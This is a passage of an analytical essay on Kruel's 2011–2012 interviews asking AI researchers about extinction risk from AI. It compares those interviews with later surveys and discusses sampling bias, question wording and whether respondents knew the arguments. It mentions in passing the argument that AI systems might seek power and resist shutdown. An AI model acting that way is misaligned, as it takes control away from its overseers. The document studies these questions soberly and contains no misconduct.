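The mean of the ten numbers is over a hundred times the median. Loveland, who expected people to evolve into something else, answered 95 percent. That answer makes up 84 percent of the total, so it mostly determines the mean. The geometric mean multiplies the answers together, so Hayes's zero makes it zero regardless of the others. Excluding the answers from Hayes, Anderson and Carrier, the geometric mean is about 0.8 percent.

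The median is the best of the three because no single extreme answer can move it far. But it leaves out everyone who answered in words, and including them means deciding what people like Levesque meant by "low". If each of the ten low answers in words counted as 0.1 percent, the median of all 20 estimates would be 0.1 percent, and if each counted as 1 percent, it would be 1 percent. The mean, which depends on the answer of one retired expert in theorem proving, would only rise from 5.7 to 6.2 percent.

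These averages also combine estimates of different events, so none of them is the probability of any particular event. Nilsson estimated the risk over a century, Legg the risk within a year of human-level AI, and Loveland the risk over all time.

Kruel's question about which existential risk mattered most avoids some of this trouble, since people can rank dangers without agreeing on what "low" means. Legg put AI first. Rohrer chose new variants of existing viruses and bacteria, and Demski chose another world war. Nilsson was more worried about terrorists with nuclear weapons, while Hayes and Uther were more worried about global warming.

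LessWrong readers complained that some of these people were confusing terrible events with extinction. Hayes was not, since he said he expected people to survive climate change but feared for civilization. Another reader pointed out that some people consider the death of half of humanity about as bad as extinction. The question encouraged such answers because it was about the effect on each person's own long-term goals. The rankings are therefore good evidence that most respondents had bigger worries than AI, but they don't reliably show which danger respondents thought most likely to kill everyone.

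### The eight later interviews

Eight more people answered on Kruel's own site. Including them could weaken the majority but not reverse it. Depending on their answers, the total who thought extinction very unlikely would be between 18 and 26 out of 36, or 50 to 72 percent.

Two of the eight, Laird and Thórisson, were probably on the calm side. IIIM, the Icelandic institute that announced their interview, said the interview had "helped dispel some concerns and misconceptions about AI" and that, "fortunately", the experts believed there were limits to the potential of computers to control everything. An institute promoting its field has a reason to stress the reassuring parts, but if the description is fair, the total on the calm side is at least 20 out of 36. AI Impacts' summary of the whole series also suggests this.

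Mahoney's view is harder to classify. He wrote a pessimistic essay about an AI that kills people by giving them everything they want, but that was more than ten years after the interviews.

The later interviews, which Gyrodiot lists under "Extra Interviews", are weak evidence of what the mainstream thought. Most of the eight people interviewed came either from other fields, like Gowers, or from the small general AI movement, like Laird and Thórisson. Koene worked on copying human brains into computers. An ordinary machine learning researcher of 2012, working on image recognition or speech, would have had little in common with any of them.

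### Were the respondents typical?

The same problem affects Kruel's 28 respondents. By a rough count, nine of them worked on general AI or had written at length about building it: Demski, Franklin, Hall, Legg, Loosemore, Orseau, Ozkural, Schmidhuber and Wang. Such specialists were a tiny part of the field but about a third of his sample.

| | General AI specialists | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
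| People | 9 | 19 |
| Thought extinction very unlikely | 4 (44%) | 14 (74%) |
| Median year for a 50% chance of human-level AI | 2030 | 2052 |

If the specialists were more worried than their colleagues, then having too many of them made the series look more worried than the field was. Suppose they were 5 percent of all AI researchers instead of 32 percent. Weighting the two groups accordingly gives

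0.05 × 44% + 0.95 × 74% ≈ 72%

who thought extinction very unlikely, compared with 64 percent of the people who answered. With groups this small, the difference in the table could easily be chance. It also isn't clear who counts as a specialist. Anderson had a startup, and Pape worked in Schmidhuber's laboratory, though moving both of them into the first group barely changes the percentages.

The gap in dates between specialists and the others is harder to dismiss. All seven specialists who gave a date for a 50% chance of human-level AI chose 2032 or earlier. Six of the seven others who gave one chose 2040 or later.

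Carl Shulman had seen a similar pattern in an earlier survey at a conference on general AI. In a comment under XiXiDu's interview with Schmidhuber, he wrote that the forecasts had peaked within the next few decades, roughly the length of the researchers' careers, and then fallen off sharply. He suspected the following reasoning:

1. A technique takes some decades to develop fully.
2. The only techniques that will ever exist are the ones the researcher already knows.
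3. So in a few decades those techniques will either have produced AI or have failed, and if they fail, AI is a very long way off.

The second step is false and would make people too confident about the near future. Another commenter doubted that the bias had much effect on Legg or Schmidhuber. He had noticed that people who looked further into the research on general AI tended to expect it sooner, even when they hoped it was far away. AI progress up to 2026 makes the specialists' early dates look more accurate than the others' late ones, so whatever bias the specialists had probably caused less error than their colleagues' caution.

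Kruel's list also lacks most of the people whose work was about to change the field. Among the 36 names on LessWrong, Legg and Schmidhuber are the main ones associated with deep learning. The list doesn't include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio or Yann LeCun, who later shared the Turing Award for it. Their answers might have differed, since in 2023 Hinton and Bengio signed the one-sentence statement that compared AI with pandemics and nuclear war, while LeCun dismissed such fears.

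Then there are the many people who never answered, whose views could outweigh all of these corrections.

Some respondents also described their colleagues, which is better evidence about mainstream opinion than their own probabilities. Franklin told XiXiDu that most AI researchers seemed "to devote little or no thought at all to AGI". Schmidhuber thought most of them didn't consider the risks relevant yet. Levesque called awareness of the risks low and said people worried less because AI had fallen well short of earlier predictions. These three disagreed about how fast an AI could improve itself, but they described the field in much the same way. Demski thought that researchers had until recently been far less aware of the risks than the general public.

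People who have never thought about a risk may act the same way as people who have judged it negligible. But if a researcher had never considered the question, the percentage they emailed back may have been their first opinion on it.

Some researchers who gave low estimates still supported safety research. Rohrer and Finin saw no need for more of it, but Uther thought it a worthwhile subject for a small number of researchers, and Demski wanted moderately more money for it because almost nobody was working on it. Franklin suspected that AGI was too distant to be a great concern but thought people should consider the problem anyway, because "The day may well come."

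*What AI Researchers Say About Risks from AI* (Krakovna, 2015) describes a similar overlap in its summary of the blogger Scott Alexander's survey of prominent researchers' public statements. Alexander found that skeptics and believers largely agreed that a few bright people should start on the preliminary problems, and that nobody should panic or ban AI research. However, he had deliberately listed only researchers who strongly supported the idea of a near-term singularity or extreme risk. His list showed that some eminent researchers were worried, which Kruel's readers could have doubted in 2011, but it couldn't show how many others in the field agreed.

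### Later surveys

More systematic surveys have since produced much higher estimates. In 2023, AI Impacts carried out the largest up to that time, with 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. Katja Grace, who led it, discussed experts' extinction predictions in the Future of Life Institute Podcast episode *Katja Grace on the Largest Survey of AI Researchers*. In 2022, a forecasting tournament put similar questions to AI experts and to "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting world events.

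| Who answered | What they were estimating | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Kruel's ten with numbers, 2011–2012 | Extinction, usually assuming a badly done AI | 0.1% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | AI causing extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | The same, within 100 years | 5% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | The same, because people cannot control advanced AI | 10% |
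| AI experts, 2022 tournament | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 0.38% |

In the table, the median probability of extinction or disempowerment caused by AI is 5 percent, but the median for the same outcome caused by losing control of AI is 10 percent, even though the first event includes the second. AI Impacts gave different versions of the question to different people, so nobody contradicted themselves, but mentioning a specific cause apparently made the outcome seem more likely. If a few words can double the median in a survey of this size, a comparison with Kruel's numbers can only be rough.

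The largest difference in wording should have made Kruel's figures higher than those from AI Impacts. He usually told people to assume that somebody had built a dangerous machine, while AI Impacts let its respondents allow for the chance that nobody would.

Other differences would instead raise the AI Impacts estimates. Its question included permanent disempowerment, which some experts think is much more likely than extinction. Its respondents were also anonymous, so they could admit to a worry without colleagues reading about it on a forum, and by 2023 they had used ChatGPT.

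Could Kruel have found a field that was just as worried as the one in 2023 and happened to hear from its calmest members? Leaving out Schmidhuber, 20 people gave an estimate in numbers or words, and 18 of the estimates were low. Suppose the true median in 2012 was 5 percent, and suppose all 18 meant less than that. Each randomly chosen researcher would then have had a 50 percent chance of answering below 5 percent, like the toss of a coin. The chance of at least 18 such answers out of 20 is

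(190 + 20 + 1) / 2^20 ≈ 0.0002,

or about 1 in 5,000. The numerator counts the ways to get 18, 19 or 20 of them. Bad luck is therefore a poor explanation for the difference. But Kruel didn't choose people at random, and neither did the people who decided whether to reply, so he could have ended up with an unusually calm group for reasons that this calculation ignores.

AI Impacts had already found a median of 5 percent in its first survey, in 2016, only four years after most of Kruel's interviews. The ImageNet result, Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and public warnings from Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk all came in between. The 2016 question also had a different form, asking people to divide 100 percent among five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad", with extinction as the example of the last. Someone who would have told Kruel "near zero" might put 5 percent on the last outcome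 to avoid leaving it blank. That can't be the whole explanation, because answers to the direct question in 2023 also had a median of 5 percent.

Selection is also a problem for the later surveys. Only about 15 percent of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted in 2023 took part, and people who worry about AI may be more eager to respond. In the 2022 tournament, 42 percent of the experts and 9 percent of the superforecasters had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members are concerned about AI. This difference might explain some of the gap between the two groups' estimates, although people who think a risk is large also have a good reason to join a movement that works on it.

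The change since 2012 is probably real, because many differences in wording and selection would have to shift the answers in the same direction to produce it by accident, but nobody can say how large it is. Kruel's median of 0.1 percent and the later 5 percent differ by a factor of 50. If the people who answered him in words meant 1 percent, his median would be 1 percent and the factor would be only 5.

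### Had they considered the arguments?

Many LessWrong readers thought the low answers came from people who didn't know the arguments. Their first piece of evidence was Franklin's warning that his replies were "half-baked". One commenter thought the warning made the rest of his answers worthless, but also took it as strong evidence that people weren't thinking much about safety, "at least at the University of Memphis".

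In his other answers, Franklin told Kruel that concern about whether AGI would be friendly had existed since the field began. He cited a 2006 workshop, perhaps the first organized event on AGI, where he had given the keynote address and a panel had discussed how to make AGI more responsible. He had therefore been around people who discussed the danger for at least five years, though he evidently hadn't worked out a probability.

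Steve Rayhawk had a more careful version of the idea. He suggested asking about AIXI and the Gödel machine partly because he suspected that experts' opinions about self-improving AI depended in part on whether they knew such models. Someone who had never heard of them might report that no approach to self-improvement was in sight, and Rayhawk thought that person's ignorance would "explain away" the report.

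"Explaining away" is a term from probability theory. An expert might say that there is no route to self-improving AI because there isn't one, or because the expert hasn't heard of it, and learning that the second is true weakens the evidence for the first. Suppose experts who know the relevant work say "no route" 80 percent of the time when there is none, and 20 percent of the time when there is one. If the odds were even beforehand, hearing this from one of them raises the probability that there is no route to

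0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2) = 80%.

If experts who don't know the work say "no route" 90 percent of the time in either case, hearing it from one of them leaves the probability at 50 percent.

Rayhawk listed other mistakes that could make experts too calm. One was to underestimate the harm of delaying safety work until better information was available. He noted that researchers who want to start at once, unlike those who argue for delay, risk embarrassment if the danger turns out to be imaginary. He couldn't think of an uncontroversial question that would detect such mistakes, so he suggested asking only about the mathematical models. He also warned that this question might affect people's other answers, and that a scientific survey would have to control for this, for example by including the question in only half of the emails.

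Kruel put the question to only some of his later respondents, including Plaisted, Demski and Uther, and left it out of his final list. At first he asked whether people were familiar with the models. A reader objected that this sounded like a password, and Kruel later asked Uther how much he had read about them.

The replies don't support a simple link between knowing about AIXI and worrying about extinction. Uther knew all the models, and knew some approximations to AIXI "quite well", and concluded that "AI is HARD". He thought people were far from optimal problem solvers but did well with limited resources, which he considered the real challenge. Demski also knew the models and put the probability of extinction at 0.1 percent. Orseau worked on this kind of theory and thought the risk "pretty low". Legg, who had written his thesis on it, gave a probability as high as 50 percent. Loveland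 gave the highest number in the series and had not heard of Hutter's work. There were too few respondents to draw a general conclusion from this pattern.

AIXI is also a strange test of whether someone has considered the danger, because a researcher can know how an ideal agent would choose its actions without knowing why it might resist being switched off. Kruel had better evidence that respondents knew about the danger. He said that he had asked them about "friendly AI" after they answered, and that many already knew the idea of making AI non-dangerous and some had heard of the Singularity Institute. One respondent knew LessWrong and Yudkowsky's work and was surprised that none of the questions mentioned paperclips.

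Kruel's respondents had therefore often heard that AI might be dangerous, but many seem to have had a different argument in mind from the one that worried LessWrong. Hayes was thinking of popular books about the singularity, and Uther was thinking of *The Terminator*. A researcher who wanted something more rigorous had few places to look. Years later, in an interview summarised in the Future of Humanity Institute's *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, Garfinkel said there was still very little writing on existential accidents with AI apart from Yudkowsky's essays and Bostrom's book, which didn't yet exist in 2011.

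Garfinkel also said that very few skeptical experts had fully engaged with the classic arguments. This supports the LessWrong readers, but it should also have made them uneasy, because the arguments hadn't yet survived criticism from their best-qualified opponents. Garfinkel, who took the long-term risks seriously, thought the classic arguments had received too little scrutiny given how much money and work people were devoting to them.

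In 2025, Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts to test whether familiarity with AI safety concepts was linked to concern about AI risk. Only 21 percent had heard of instrumental convergence, the thesis Bostrom set out in 2012, and the least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such concepts. But 78 percent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so most of them apparently held that view without knowing one of the main arguments for it.

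The correlation is what the LessWrong readers would have predicted, but it doesn't show whether learning about instrumental convergence makes people worry or whether worried people are more likely to read about it. The obvious test is to show skeptics the arguments and see whether they change their minds.

A group of forecasting researchers brought together people concerned about AI and people skeptical of the danger, and had them study and discuss each other's reasons. The groups started about 20 percentage points apart on the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI, and neither moved much toward the other. The researchers then looked for short-term events that would change people's minds. One of the best they found would be expected to close the gap by only about 1 point.

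The groups' estimates were closer over a longer period. For the next thousand years, the skeptics gave a median probability of 30 percent that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being, and the concerned group gave 40 percent. Some of the original disagreement was therefore about how soon things would happen rather than whether AI could be dangerous. Kruel's respondents may also have disagreed about timing, as Loveland and Nilsson seem to have done.

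Ignorance probably explains some of the low answers in Kruel's series, especially the ones that attacked films or assumed that a dangerous machine would need emotions. It explains the rest poorly, because Carrier supported the Singularity Institute and Demski had argued about the risk with Yudkowsky on the phone, yet both gave low figures.

### Attitudes and the risk itself

One commenter on the Schmidhuber interview asked why anyone should consult experts who had been wrong about AI for decades. He guessed that experts surveyed in 1960 would have predicted human-level AI around 1980, and that taxi drivers would make better forecasters. Another reader, jmmcd, replied that the interviews were "an attitudes survey, not a fact-finding mission," meant to find out whether mainstream academics considered AI an existential risk.

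The series is properly read as evidence of what AI researchers believed, but its readers kept treating it as evidence about the danger itself. So did Kruel, who deferred to experts on AI as he did on climate change.

Researchers' opinions can be informative if they have relevant knowledge. A third commenter thought forecasts should improve as a technology gets closer, because researchers learn what the real difficulties are, so a forecast from 2011 deserved more trust than one from 1960. This is reasonable for the date of human-level AI but less convincing for extinction. Nobody in 2011 had a machine remotely like the one in the question, and years of work on planning or theorem proving offered little practice in predicting how it would treat people. Kruel's respondents had nothing comparable to the long record of temperatures that climate scientists can use to check their models.

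One reader told Kruel that asking Franklin was like asking the physicist Ernest Rutherford about the atomic bomb in 1930. Rutherford did dismiss the idea of getting useful power from atoms as "moonshine" in 1933, twelve years before scientists built a bomb. But famous mistakes are a biased sample, because people remember the experts who wrongly dismissed an idea and forget the many who were right to. Rutherford's mistake shows that a leading scientist can be badly wrong about his own subject, but it doesn't show that Franklin was wrong about his.

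Another critic said that ordinary, narrow AI was a completely different subject from general AI, and that experts tend to overestimate how far their expertise extends. Kruel answered that he had chosen his respondents mainly for their influence. They had students and colleagues, and one of them might have the insight that led to a dangerous advance. On this view, their opinions mattered even if they were wrong.

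*Facing ai extinction* (2023), an article by an AI researcher, illustrates a further problem with deferring to experts. Before 2012, its author knew the argument that AI systems would seek power and resist being shut down, but assumed that researchers "must have good reasons not to be worried". After ten years in the field, the author concluded that the main reasons were cultural and historical. AI had been through several cycles of hype and disappointment, and researchers had learned to distrust grand claims.

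Levesque had told Kruel much the same in 2012, attributing the field's lack of concern to its record of missed predictions. That record is a sensible reason to doubt the next prediction, but not to think that a human-level machine would be safe. And if many researchers were calm because they trusted that their colleagues had looked into the risk, then 18 low answers are much weaker evidence than 18 independent judgments would be. To find out how much weaker, Kruel would have had to ask each researcher where their confidence came from.
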